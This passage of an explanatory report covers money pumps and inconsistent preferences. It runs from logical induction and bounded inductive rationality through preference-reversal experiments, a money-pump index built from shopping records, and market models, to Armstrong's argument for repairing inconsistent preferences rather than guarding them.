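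The market maker finds its prices only approximately, so the trader may make a small profit. But the method limits that profit to 50 cents on the first day, 25 cents on the second, and half the previous day's limit on each later day, so the total always stays below $1.

Another part, the budgeter, gives each trader a loss limit. If a trader with a $10 budget could already be $8 down, and today's order could lose another $4 in the same circumstances, the budgeter halves the order. Once a trader could have lost its whole budget, it can't trade any more. This is the fixed loss limit again, applied to the imagined exploiters instead of the agent. The budgets are needed because the agent next pools all the traders, and one trader's enormous losses could otherwise hide another's gains.

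The last part, the trading firm, does the pooling. It works through a list that contains every efficiently computable trader, and adds one a day. It runs each trader with a budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It also scales down the trades, so that trader number k with a budget of b dollars counts for

1/2^(k+b)

of its full size. With these weights, all the traders together can never lose more than $2. If any one of them could make unlimited profits, its share of them would eventually outweigh that $2, and the firm would make unlimited profits too.

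Each day the agent works out the firm's orders and has the market maker set prices against them. The firm can never make as much as $1, so no trader on the list can exploit the agent.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Among other things, this condition means that the agent's probability for any statement must eventually settle down. If it kept moving between 40% and 60%, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 cents and sell at 60, which is a money pump. The agent also learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a remote digit of π is 7, provided nobody can predict such digits efficiently.

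But the condition allows any finite loss. The construction implies a limit on what each trader can take, and a calculation by the author shows how little comfort it offers. The firm makes less than $1 and its other traders lose at most $2, so trader number k with a budget of b dollars can gain at most

3 × 2^(k+b)

dollars from the day it joins the firm. For the tenth trader with a $1 budget, that is $6,144. For the fortieth, it is about $6.6 trillion. Few agents could afford to wait for the guarantee to take effect.

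The process can also be extremely slow. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a series of theorems that are easy to state but increasingly hard to prove, with proofs that might take 1 day, 10 days, 100 days and so on. Suppose the agent prices each new theorem at 90 cents when it should be $1. To limit its risk, the simple trader in their argument waits for one proof before it buys the next share. It buys a share in the second theorem on day 2 and gets the proof on day 10. It then buys a share in the tenth theorem, whose proof arrives on day one billion. After 2.7 million years, it has made 30 cents on three shares. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a cleverer trader would profit faster, but their result doesn't say how soon the agent's prices will improve.

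The authors describe the method as theoretically interesting but impractical. The market maker finds its prices by a brute-force search through possible sets of beliefs, and the agent has no way to decide which questions to spend time on. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a particular task.

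The agent is also vulnerable to stronger traders. Someone with enough computing power to work out remote digits of π can buy the right digit for 10 cents and collect $1. The agent can simulate a wider class of traders, but this takes more computation. Narrowing the class lets the agent run faster but makes it easier to exploit.

Logical induction also gives the coffee drinker no way to keep inconsistent valuations and stay safe. An agent that posts one price for each thing it trades can't have cyclic preferences at that moment, because the prices rank those things. Logical induction gradually replaces inconsistent valuations with consistent ones.

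### Testing promises of something better

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to choices. For each decision in a sequence, the agent picks an option, estimates the reward it will get, between 0 and 1, and then receives the actual reward. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward.

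The agent has to meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent's own estimates, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the predictions.

Suppose that in every round the agent can take 60 cents for certain or take a bet that pays $1 if a remote binary digit of π is 1. One hypothesis recommends the 60 cents and predicts a reward of exactly that amount. Its prediction is always right, so the agent can't keep rejecting it and must eventually estimate its own reward at 60 cents or more. Since the agent's estimates can't be too high on average, it must also earn at least 60 cents on average. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays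 only 50 cents on average, so the agent has to take the certain money almost every time.

The same argument gives a general protection against losing money. If each round includes an option with a guaranteed reward, and the agent can identify that option efficiently, then the agent's long-run average reward will be at least the average guaranteed amount. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as immunity to schemes for extracting money.

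That immunity depends on what counts as a reward. Under the theory, the agent seeks the highest reward in the current round, whatever happens later. Suppose each swap is a round, and the coffee drinker gets a reward of, say, 0.5 for keeping a cup and 0.6 for exchanging it for one they prefer, even after paying the cent. They will go around the cycle forever, and because 0.6 a round is more than the 0.5 they could have guaranteed, this behaviour is consistent with the theory. The drinker would be safe if each round lasted a whole day and the reward were the money left at the end of it. They would then learn to refuse the swaps, but only because the reward would no longer depend on their taste in coffee.

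### An auction among hypotheses

An agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction in each round. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if that is less. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore runs out of money. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance in every round, so even one with a terrible record can eventually afford another test.

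The size of the allowance determines how quickly the agent learns and how much it can be fooled. Suppose one hypothesis reliably earns 40 cents a round and bids that amount, while a better one further down the list starts with nothing and must save more than 40 cents to win its first auction. The table compares Oesterheld and colleagues' example allowance with a more generous one that also meets their requirements. The calculations are original to this report.

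| Allowance for hypothesis i in round n | Rounds before the fifth hypothesis can win | Rounds before the tenth can win | Most the agent can overestimate per round, averaged over 1,000 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1/(n × i²) | about 12,400 | about 130 quadrillion | 1.2 cents |
| $1/(√n × i²) | 33 | 430 | 10 cents |

With the smaller allowance, hypotheses that make false promises can't mislead the agent by much, but the agent may never discover a good hypothesis that is tenth on its list. With the larger one, the agent finds the good hypothesis quickly, but false promises have many more chances to mislead it. Either allowance is acceptable under the theory, because both lead to the same behaviour in the limit.

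The guarantee is also weak against an opponent who can predict the agent. In a game, it ensures only the best worst-case payoff the agent could get by always playing the same move. In rock-paper-scissors, every move can lose, so the agent may lose every round and still meet both conditions. A low-regret learner avoids this by choosing at random.

Oesterheld and colleagues decided not to require randomness, partly because an agent might not have a random source that its opponent can't predict. They also think minimising regret can be a mistake. In one of their examples, the rewards depend on how likely the agent is to pick the first of two options. If it always picks the first, it earns 75 cents, but its regret is 25 cents because the second would have paid $1. If it always picks the second, it has no regret but earns only 25 cents. This is a good reason not to define rationality as low regret,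 but an agent that mostly plays games like rock-paper-scissors would still be safer with a random number generator.

### Monitoring the monitor

Every monitor is a rule, so an exploiter can study it. Someone who knows the drinker's annual limit can take $4.99 and wait for January, and someone who knows the formula for an alarm can take a little less than it detects. The agent could add a second monitor to catch people who evade the first, but they can study that one too. Extra alarms also take effort to run and produce more false alarms. With ten independent alarms, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per year, there is a 40% chance that at least one will go off in a year when no one exploits the agent.

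No monitor can be perfect, because Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent can't test every hypothesis computable within some time limit unless it takes more time than that itself. Suppose it could. Then one of those hypotheses could calculate what the agent was about to choose, recommend something else and promise the maximum reward. The agent would never follow this advice, so it would never test the hypothesis, although it is supposed to test any hypothesis that keeps promising more. However powerful an agent is, there will therefore always be some strategies it can't test.

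For a broad range of time limits, the auction needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses it tests, by a factor that can grow as slowly as one likes. This helps an agent whose likely exploiters have less computing power than it has, but it doesn't help much if they can get a slightly faster computer.

The coffee drinker needs protection only from people who would bother to pursue a few cents, not from every computable strategy. An agent with more to lose has to guess how capable its opponents are, and no monitor can replace that guess.

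Some critics say that certain infinite series of offers can exploit even a consistent agent, one that follows expected utility theory. Gustafsson tries to rebut this objection in *Money-Pump Arguments*. If he is right, full consistency protects an agent however clever the exploiter is, provided the agent can do the computation that worried Savage in his example of the digit of π.

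## What experiments and market models show

Every protective rule has drawbacks, so whether one is worth following depends partly on how easily people can be money-pumped in practice. Psychologists and economists have studied this mainly through preference reversal, in which a person chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they turned down. An experimenter who makes them trade according to both answers can take their money.

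### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets with roughly equal average value. Each pair had a "P bet", with a high probability of a modest prize, and a "$ bet", with a lower probability of a large one. For example, one P bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. It was paired with a $ bet that offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

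In the first experiment, 173 male students chose a bet from each pair. About an hour later, they stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. No real money was involved. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the $ bet every time they had chosen the P bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it.

Another 14 students played for real money and could win up to $8. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter drew a random offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold the bet for that amount, and otherwise the student played it. Asking too much could therefore only make a student miss a good offer. Even so, in 32% of all responses students chose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet, while only 5% showed the opposite reversal.

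Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, but not far enough. This raises the price of the $ bet much more than that of the P bet. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point.

Lichtenstein had already tried to turn a reversal into a money pump in May 1968, the date given in Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein*. In the transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student prefers bet B, which has a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, to bet A, which has an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. But he prices A at 550 points and B at 400. She then talks him through three trades.

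| Trade | Student gives | Student receives | Points lost so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 550 points | Bet A | 550 |
| 2 | Bet A | Bet B | 550 |
| 3 | Bet B | 401 points | 149 |

The student saw at once that he was losing, but he couldn't find an answer he wanted to change. To be consistent, he would have had to price A below 400, and he thought it was worth more. He also considered choosing A over B, but said he would be happier playing B. The trades were imaginary, and the first one assumed that he would buy A at the price he had set for selling it. People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, so he might have refused that trade if the points had been worth money.

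A reversal doesn't have to come from cyclic preferences. Braga's *Preference Reversal* (2003) describes a 1990 experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman in which people also chose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. In 620 reversals, the sum lay between the two prices the person had given. Only 10% of these were cycles, in which the person chose the $ bet over the sum, the sum over the P bet, and the P bet over the $ bet. In about two thirds, the person chose the sum over both bets, despite having priced the $ bet above it.

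Most of these people therefore made consistent choices, unlike the coffee drinker, whose choices form a cycle even without prices. But they priced the $ bet too high to match those choices. They could have avoided the pump by never naming a price and only accepting or refusing definite offers.

### A casino in Las Vegas

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, held an experiment on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas to test whether people take more care over larger sums and whether gamblers avoid mistakes that college students make. A professional dealer ran the game for ten weeks, and 44 people completed 53 games, each lasting one to four hours. Seven of the players were dealers themselves.

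Players bought 250 chips and chose what each chip was worth, from 5 cents to $5. Nobody chose more than 25 cents, and most games used 5-cent chips. The largest win was $83.50, the largest loss was $82.75, and players lost $2.36 a game on average.

The players chose between the two bets in each of 20 pairs, then priced each bet separately. In half of the pairs, the bets gained money on average. The other half were mirror images that lost money on average, and players could pay the dealer to avoid them.

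| Bets | When the player chose | Number of choices | Later prices implied the opposite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable | P bet | 229 | 81% |
| Favourable | $ bet | 255 | 10% |
| Unfavourable | $ bet | 112 | 76% |
| Unfavourable | P bet | 236 | 20% |

The unfavourable bets help to rule out two simple explanations. Players might have overpriced the favourable $ bets as a bargaining tactic, or because they enjoyed playing and didn't want to sell. Either motive would also have made them offer less to get rid of unfavourable $ bets. Instead, they offered to pay too much, as one would expect if they started from the large amount they could lose.

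The casino study shows that reversals occur among gamblers playing for real money, as well as among students playing for imaginary money. The dealer never traded on the inconsistencies, so the study doesn't measure how much an exploiter could have taken. The stakes were also small by casino standards, and the players had chosen them.

Economists at first suspected that reversals came from careless answers. According to Braga, David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They gave one group a fixed payment and let another actually play or sell its bets. The two kinds of reversal in Braga's tables add up to about 35% of responses in each group.

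### Pumping people for real money

In *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) traded on people's answers. Participants chose between the bets in each of six pairs and priced all twelve bets, then repeated both tasks in a second run. They knew that the experimenter could make any trade consistent with their answers, but not that he planned a money pump. If someone chose the P bet but priced it at $3 and the $ bet at $5, the experimenter sold them the $ bet for $5, swapped it for the P bet, and bought that back for $3, so the participant lost $2.

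He did this once for every reversal, between the first and second runs. A comparison group made the same decisions without being exploited. The table gives Braga's averages for bets with expected values between $1 and $4. The size of a reversal is the difference between the two prices, which is also the amount lost to the pump.

| Group | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Size, first run | Size, second run |
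| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pumped | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Not pumped | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

Braga concludes that people become less inconsistent after a money pump has exploited them. The number of reversals fell by about a third in the pumped group and by only a ninth in the comparison group. But the pumped group started with more reversals and ended with almost the same number as the comparison group, so part of its improvement may have been a return to a normal level. Reversals also became smaller in both groups, so it is hard to attribute that change entirely to the pump.

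Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, made the lesson much more obvious. For one pair of bets at a time, their 83 participants said which bet they preferred and named a fair price for each. Anyone whose answers conflicted immediately lost money in a round of trades like Berg and colleagues'. They then answered again about the same pair, and the trades were repeated until their answers agreed.

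On the first pair, 29 people reversed and took an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. The next table, calculated from Braga's figures, separates people who had already lost money to the pump from those who hadn't.

| Pair | Reversed, among people already pumped | Reversed, among people not yet pumped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | no one pumped yet | 29 of 83 |
| Second | 5 of 29 | 11 of 54 |
| Third | 1 of 40 | 6 of 43 |

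By the third pair, people who had lost money reversed less often than people who never had, although they had been more inconsistent at the start. The numbers are small, so chance could explain the gap. The drop in reversals among the original 29 people, from all of them to five and then to none, is more convincing.

Braga points out that Chu and Chu's participants never played the bets. They could state any preferences and still be safe from the money pump, as long as their answers were consistent with each other.

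### What the subjects learned

Participants in these experiments had to make any trade that their answers implied, so they could protect themselves only by changing their answers. They couldn't stop dealing with the experimenter or refuse to take back a bet they had given up. The experiments therefore can't show whether people would have protected themselves by refusing to trade.

They might have changed them for several reasons, which lead to different behaviour once the exploiter has gone.

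| Possible lesson | Reversals when no one can exploit them | Price of a long shot on its own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be careful when someone can trade on your answers | Return | Unchanged |
| Always give the bet you chose the higher price | Stay low | Unchanged |
| Long shots are worth less than they seem | Stay low | Falls |

The first two are protective rules. The third corrects a valuation, and so comes closer to making the person's preferences consistent.

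Chu and Chu's experiment can't separate these lessons, because the exploiter was there throughout. *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2001; journal version 2003) tested whether the lesson carried over to decisions that no one exploited. The new bets were hypothetical, with experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear as prizes. People who had been through the money pump reversed less often in these decisions too, mainly because they put lower prices on the $ bets (summarised in Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007, *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*).

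This counts against the first lesson, since nobody could make money from an answer about a grizzly bear. A later study by Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren, which Loomes and colleagues also describe, bears on the other two. After a money pump, people tended to put lower values on unlikely prizes even when they priced them alone, with no second bet to be consistent with. A rule of pricing the chosen bet higher wouldn't have this effect. Explaining the pump with hypothetical examples also reduced reversals, so people didn't have to lose money to learn.

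Participants therefore seem to have learned something about long shots. It is less clear whether their new prices were correct. Suppose someone really values a $ bet at $5 but cuts their price to $3 to be safe. If they then sell it for $3.50, they give up $1.50 in value. In that case, lowering every price for a long shot would be another protective rule that costs money. A direct test would offer the person a choice between the bet and $4, with no money pump involved. Tversky and his colleagues' results suggest that most people would take the $4, which would make the lower price an improvement.

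Market experience may not teach the same thing. Loomes and colleagues had people trade repeatedly in markets without a money pump. The gap between what people would pay for a bet and what they would accept for it shrank with repetition, but preference reversals did not become less common. An earlier experiment by James Cox and David Grether had found that they did. In their auctions, the person who asked the least for a bet sold it at the second-lowest asking price. By Braga's figures, inconsistent responses fell from 29 of 60 in the first round to 18 of 60 in the fifth.

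Imitation may explain some of that fall. In an auction with five people, the second-lowest price is below what most of them asked for. If people move their next price towards the one they have just seen, their prices will drift down. Loomes and colleagues expect this to affect $ bets most, because people are less sure what those bets are worth. The reversals would then become rarer even if nobody had learned anything about their own tastes. Cox and Grether did find that people asked for more after seeing a higher market price.

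People may also have had consistent preferences all along but made errors in expressing them. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed earlier experiments and found that when people have a financial reason to answer truthfully, a model of stable preferences with random errors fits the data as well as any model could. If that is right, people who face a money pump learn to make fewer mistakes. The pump would still make money from anyone who had to honour a mistaken price, but much less from someone who could reconsider before each trade.

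Gentler methods may also reduce the mistakes. Wedell and Bockenholt (1990), in *Moderation of Preference Reversals in the Long Run*, asked people to choose between and price bets that they would play once, ten times or 100 times. The usual reversals appeared for single plays but were less common for repeated ones. As a rule of thumb, the student in Lichtenstein's interview could have imagined playing each bet 100 times. Each would have earned about 38,500 points on average, so it is hard to justify pricing them 150 points apart per play.

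### Measuring a pump in shopping records

In laboratory experiments, researchers ask people directly to make choices and state prices. Shopping records show only what people bought and what it cost, but economists can use them to estimate how much money someone could have pumped out of a household.

Suppose a shopper buys one coffee and two teas in a week when coffee costs $1 and tea costs $2. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys two coffees and one tea. The numbers come from an example in *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2026), and "coffee" and "tea" are this report's labels for the goods.

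| Week | Cost of the drinks bought | Cost of the other week's drinks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $5 | $4 |
| 2 | $5 | $4 |

An exploiter who starts with one coffee and two teas can sell them to the shopper for $5 in the first week and buy two coffees and one tea for $4. In the second week, she sells those to the shopper for $5 and buys back her original stock for $4. She has made $2, and the shopper has bought the same drinks at the same prices as in the shop.

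Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum turned this idea into a money pump index in 2011. Write xₖ for the goods bought on occasion k, pₖ for the prices at the time, and pₖ·xₖ for the total cost. For a cycle of K purchases, in which the purchase after the last is the first again, the index is

[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₃) + … + p_K·(x_K − x₁)] / [p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂ + … + p_K·x_K].

The index is the exploiter's profit divided by what the shopper spent. In the example, it is $2/$10, or 20%. For a household with several such cycles, the index is the mean or median over all of them.

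Economists had usually tested only whether a household's purchases could all have come from one consistent set of preferences. The index also measures the size of any failure, so it distinguishes a household that fails by a few cents from one that fails by a fifth of its budget.

Lanier and colleagues measure the total that an exploiter could take across all of a household's purchases instead of averaging over cycles. She can match each bundle of goods with the prices from any other occasion, as long as she buys exactly what she sells. Finding the most profitable match is a problem in optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that can be used to decide, for example, which bakery should supply which café to minimize the total delivery cost. Here the prices correspond to the bakeries and the bundles to the cafés.

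They prove that this total equals the smallest amount of value the shopper can have wasted, whatever their tastes, if they care about the value of the goods minus the money spent. The two-week example shows why. Let the first week's drinks be worth a dollars to the shopper and the second week's be worth b. Switching would have improved the first week by

(b − 4) − (a − 5) = b − a + 1,

and the second week by

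(a − 4) − (b − 5) = a − b + 1.

The two improvements add up to $2, whatever a and b are.

Lanier and colleagues show that in the long run, an exploiter who knows only how often each set of prices occurs and how often the shopper buys each bundle can make as much per purchase as one who knows the whole sequence of prices and purchases in advance.

However, the total can count harmless behaviour as pumpable. Suppose someone buys one coffee in a week when it costs $1. The next week a friend visits, so they buy two, at $2 each. They would have saved $1 by buying two in the first week and one in the second, so their total is $1. Echenique and colleagues' index avoids this mistake because it counts only cycles in which the shopper could have afforded each bundle when they bought the one before it. Here, the $1 spent in the first week wouldn't have bought two coffees.

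A positive result also doesn't show what went wrong. The shopper who bought more tea when it was expensive may have been going by the other week's prices. Lanier and colleagues show that if a shopper's mistaken prices occur as often as the real ones do, their method can recover the shopper's true tastes from enough data. Such a shopper could protect themselves by reading the price list, without changing any preferences.

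The index also does not measure money that anyone has lost to an exploiter. In the example, the shopper pays $10 whether they buy from the exploiter or from the shop. The exploiter's $2 is the saving that the shopper missed, and she could collect it only if the drinks kept for a week or came from a willing supplier.

### When sellers compete

Whether someone can profit from a money pump may depend on how many others are trying to. In *Money Pumps in the Market* (2008), the economists Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler found that traders who judge by sampling can be exploited in a market. In a simple version of this method, a person looks at one past result of each option and picks the option whose result was best.

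A simplified example, which is not from the paper, shows the danger. A ticket has a 20% chance of paying $10, so it is worth $2 on average. A buyer looks at one past result for each seller's ticket and takes that result as the ticket's value. If the buyer sees a win, they will pay up to $10 for that ticket. If they see several wins, they buy the cheapest of those tickets.

A lone seller charges just under $10. The buyer sees a win one time in five, and then loses about $8 on average, so the average loss is $1.60 per visit. With n sellers, each could still charge just under $10 and sell only to buyers who saw no other ticket win. In equilibrium, every price that a seller uses must be equally profitable, so together the sellers take

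n × 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹ × $8

per visit.

| Sellers | Chance that the buyer buys a ticket | Average loss per visit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | $1.60 |
| 2 | 36% | $2.56 |
| 5 | 67% | $3.28 |
| 10 | 89% | $2.15 |
| 20 | 99% | 46 cents |

Adding sellers at first makes the buyer worse off, because it raises the chance that at least one of them has a win to show. Competition reduces the loss only when there are so many sellers that the buyer usually sees several wins and can compare prices.

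If the buyer demanded a margin of $2 before buying, the average loss against a lone seller would fall to $1.20. Valuing the ticket at the average of ten past results, instead of at a single result, would reduce the loss to about 32 cents.

In *Safety in Markets*, David Laibson and Leeat Yariv model consumers who may keep changing their minds about the future and may be wrong about what they will do later. In a competitive equilibrium, these consumers still never make a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with.

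Suppose a worker would pay $5 in January to lock their savings away until December, and another $5 in June to get them out. If only one bank offers the service, it can collect $10 from the worker, whose savings end up as accessible as they were at the start. If several banks can lock and unlock accounts at no cost to themselves, each can win the worker's business by charging less than the others, until both services are free and the worker loses nothing by changing their mind.

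The two models differ mainly in what the customer gets wrong. The worker knows what each bank offers and can recognise a lower fee, but the ticket buyer doesn't know what the tickets are worth, so an honest seller can't attract the buyer with a better deal. If the honest seller charges $1.90 for a certain $2, the buyer sees a gain of 10 cents, while a rival whose last ticket won can charge $9 and seem to offer a gain of $1.

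Laibson and Yariv's result also requires that a consumer's satisfaction in each period depend only on what they consume in that period. Without this condition, sure losses can occur even in competitive markets. The condition excludes the coffee drinker, because no measure of satisfaction fits their cyclic tastes. Dealers offering the same swap would still undercut each other's fees, but three exploiters who each sell a different swap don't compete with each other.

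Competition doesn't remove real costs either. If opening and closing the worker's account costs a bank $1 each time, the worker will still pay $2 to end up where they started. A worker who avoids a sure loss may still save less than they had hoped.

### Why visible pumps are rare

People readily reverse their preferences in experiments, yet nobody seems to make a living by exploiting this. One reason may be that there is too little money in it. Glenn Harrison calculated in 1994 that inconsistent answers in one experiment had cost participants an average of 0.64 cents per decision, or about 12 cents when the decision counted. Braga objects that this is only a lower limit, because nobody can observe what a bet is worth to a person. On one plausible assumption, the true cost of a mispriced bet would be four times as high.

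Even 48 cents is well below the $3.27 that Berg and colleagues' pump took for an average reversal in the first run. The pump was so profitable because people had to buy bets at the prices they had named for selling them. Outside the laboratory, an exploiter has to find out someone's prices, get them to agree to each trade and pay the cost of arranging it. These obstacles probably explain why nobody builds a business on small reversals, but not why larger ones go unexploited.

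Vague preferences are another possible obstacle to a money pump. The student in Lichtenstein's interview priced bet A at 500 points, then 650, then 550. An exploiter who bought it for 600, hoping to sell it back to him for 650, could easily have lost money. But people with vague preferences are also easier to influence. In a 2003 study that Loomes and colleagues mention, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found that arbitrary numbers swayed people's valuations, even in repeated markets. A seller who mentions a high number may therefore get a customer to overpay without leading them through a cycle of trades.

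People may be more consistent about things they want to buy. Peter Bohm offered a used Volvo and a used Opel to 26 students who were looking for a car, and asked them to choose one and bid for both. None bid more for the car they hadn't chosen. Bohm took this as a reason not to assume that preference reversals occur outside the laboratory. Braga thinks this conclusion is too strong, because the cars may not have resembled a P bet and a $ bet, and the students had five days to think about a single pair.

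Chu and Chu's participants learned to avoid a pump after an average of 1.7 rounds, so quick learning can explain why simple pumps don't last. But they lost money within minutes and could see why. Braga notes that people get frequent feedback on newspapers and coffee, but not on houses or jobs. Mr. S. might change jobs only once every few years, and by then he could easily blame his losses on something else.

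Learning also can't explain why so few people seem to fall for a pump even once. Loomes and colleagues think that clear-cut money pumps usually occur only in confidence tricks, and that people probably avoid these more through simple habits, such as ignoring unexpected offers at the door or by email, than through consistent preferences. This is the most direct support for protective rules in these studies, but it is a conjecture that their experiment didn't test. It explains how someone could be easy to pump in a laboratory, where they have agreed to trade, but hard to pump at home.

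Money pumps may be common but disguised. *Real-world examples of money-pumping* suggests looking for cases where the victim pays in one form and gets paid in another. One contributor recalled a fictional swindler who accepted sandwiches from his schoolmates, then sold them back when the schoolmates were hungry. Each trade gave the schoolmates something they wanted at the time, first the pleasure of sharing and then lunch. Penny auctions, in which bidders pay for every bid whether or not they win, may be closer to real exploitation, but another contributor pointed to evidence that customers gradually catch on and leave.

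The most persuasive example suggested was a person who borrows against their salary every month for decades. If the loan costs $50 a month, they pay $6,000 over ten years to get each month's money two weeks early. They could have kept nearly all of that by spending a little less for a few months, just once, to shift their budget by two weeks. Someone replied that a strong and perfectly steady preference for having money sooner would produce the same behaviour. That could be right about a borrower who would refuse the cheaper plan after seeing both written out, but a borrower who would switch at once has been paying for something they didn't want.

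## Guarding inconsistent preferences or replacing them

A borrower who finds out they have been paying $50 a month for something they don't want can respond in two ways. They can stay as impatient as they are and adopt a rule against borrowing from next month's salary. Or they can work out what having money two weeks sooner is worth to them and use that figure in every later decision. The rule is quicker to adopt, but Armstrong argued in 2009 that replacing inconsistent preferences is wiser than guarding them.

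### The cost of staying alert

Armstrong thought that most people who could fall for a money pump keep as many of their preferences as they can and watch out for tricks, rather than overhauling their preferences. In their most common transactions, they end up behaving consistently. He thought the drawback was the strain of having one set of preferences and acting on another. An agent that guards its preferences this way has to ask whether it likes an offer, and then whether accepting would be safe given the offers that might follow. The order of offers also determines what it ends up with, as he found with his three films, and it might have picked something else after some thought.

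He expected the strain to grow because transaction costs, which shield people from most of the consequences of inconsistency, keep falling. If a swap costs $6 to arrange and the agent would pay $5 for it, no one can profit from offering it. If the cost drops to $1, an exploiter can keep up to $4 a swap, so the agent starts to get offers that weren't worth making before.

The longer each check takes, the sooner guarding inconsistent preferences takes more effort than repairing them. The table assumes, for illustration, that repairing them would take 40 hours.

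| Time to check an offer | Offers before repair saves time | At one offer a day | At 100 offers a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One minute | 2,400 | 6.6 years | 24 days |
| One second | 144,000 | 395 years | 3.9 years |

Armstrong's argument is therefore much weaker against a guard that looks up a name or compares the offer with a short list than against one that requires the agent to work out where each offer leads, where it is strong. An agent that repairs its preferences may also have work left after 40 hours if new goods keep appearing.

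Repairing the preferences invites a complaint similar to his about the order of offers, because the result depends on which preference is reversed. The coffee drinker prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Reversing the first preference makes two lumps the favourite, reversing the second makes it three, and reversing the third makes it one. All three repairs are consistent, so the drinker needs some other reason to choose among them. But an exploiter can't make that choice for the drinker by deciding which cup they start with.

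Armstrong took the argument further than many people would accept, concluding that people should stop being cautious about small gambles they can freely trade. Suppose one contract pays ¥20,000 if a coin lands heads, and another pays ¥20,000 if the same coin lands tails. Together they are worth exactly ¥20,000, and a buyer has no reason to pay more for one than the other, so in a free market each should cost ¥10,000. Someone cautious enough to sell one for ¥9,000 gives the buyer ¥1,000.

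In reply to readers, he wrote that this argument was as strong and as weak as the matching argument for independence, and that people outside finance needn't worry much about either in practice. The seller can also avoid the ¥1,000 loss more easily by looking up the market price before selling, without changing how cautious they are.

### Choices that come up only once

Armstrong later limited his argument in the post *In conclusion*, which recommends expected utility for nearly all decisions, but not for rare and extreme ones that nobody can turn into a money pump and that the agent won't face often enough for luck to even out. One example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands a small sum and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the money. Armstrong thought an agent could refuse if it expected to meet such a stranger only once, but had to use expected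 utility if it expected to do so a vast number of times. He himself would count a huge spread of possible outcomes against a gamble.

Suppose a $1 lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of paying $2 million, so it is worth $2 on average. Someone who buys one ticket will almost certainly lose the dollar, but someone who buys 10 million tickets in separate draws can expect about ten wins and a profit of $10 million, with only about a 3% chance of losing money overall. Refusing a single ticket therefore looks like a matter of taste, but refusing all 10 million means giving up a large and likely profit.

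It is hard to say when extreme choices have become common enough to count. Armstrong's test is whether the agent can still easily avoid money pumps just by looking out for them. An agent could pass this test and still be unsafe. If someone takes 10 cents from it on each trade and its results vary by $10, looking out for pumps will seem easy because it never notices one. A better test is how large a loss the agent could miss. The agent should also count different extreme gambles together, since someone who faces a new one every year isn't making a one-off choice.

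### The search for harm

The case for guarding inconsistent preferences begins with doubts about how much harm they do. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), reviewed 107 articles that mention money pumps or Dutch books in connection with transitivity. None described a real person being repeatedly exploited through cyclic choices among three or more options. Of 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related effects, only four tested whether people lost money because of them, and in all four the reversals or their cost shrank after people had experienced the money pump.

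They also asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. The researchers suggested ten studies, and only one seemed worth a closer look. In that study, people bet as though two events together were more likely than one of them alone, but the money was imaginary.

Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for costs doesn't show that there are none. Researchers may have taken the costs for granted, or had trouble publishing studies that found nothing. The four studies with real losses also support replacement at least as much as guarding, because the participants protected themselves by changing their answers.

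Some of the evidence concerns beliefs. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, almost all economists, to estimate several probabilities about prostate cancer screening. They then checked whether each person's answers were consistent under Bayes' rule and whether they matched the medical evidence. Arkes and colleagues report that the correlation between consistency and accuracy was zero, and that the most consistent economist was the least accurate. The study found no sign that inconsistent beliefs had harmed anyone. But the men's beliefs didn't explain whether they had taken the screening test, so accurate beliefs apparently made no difference either, which makes the study weak evidence that inconsistency is harmless.

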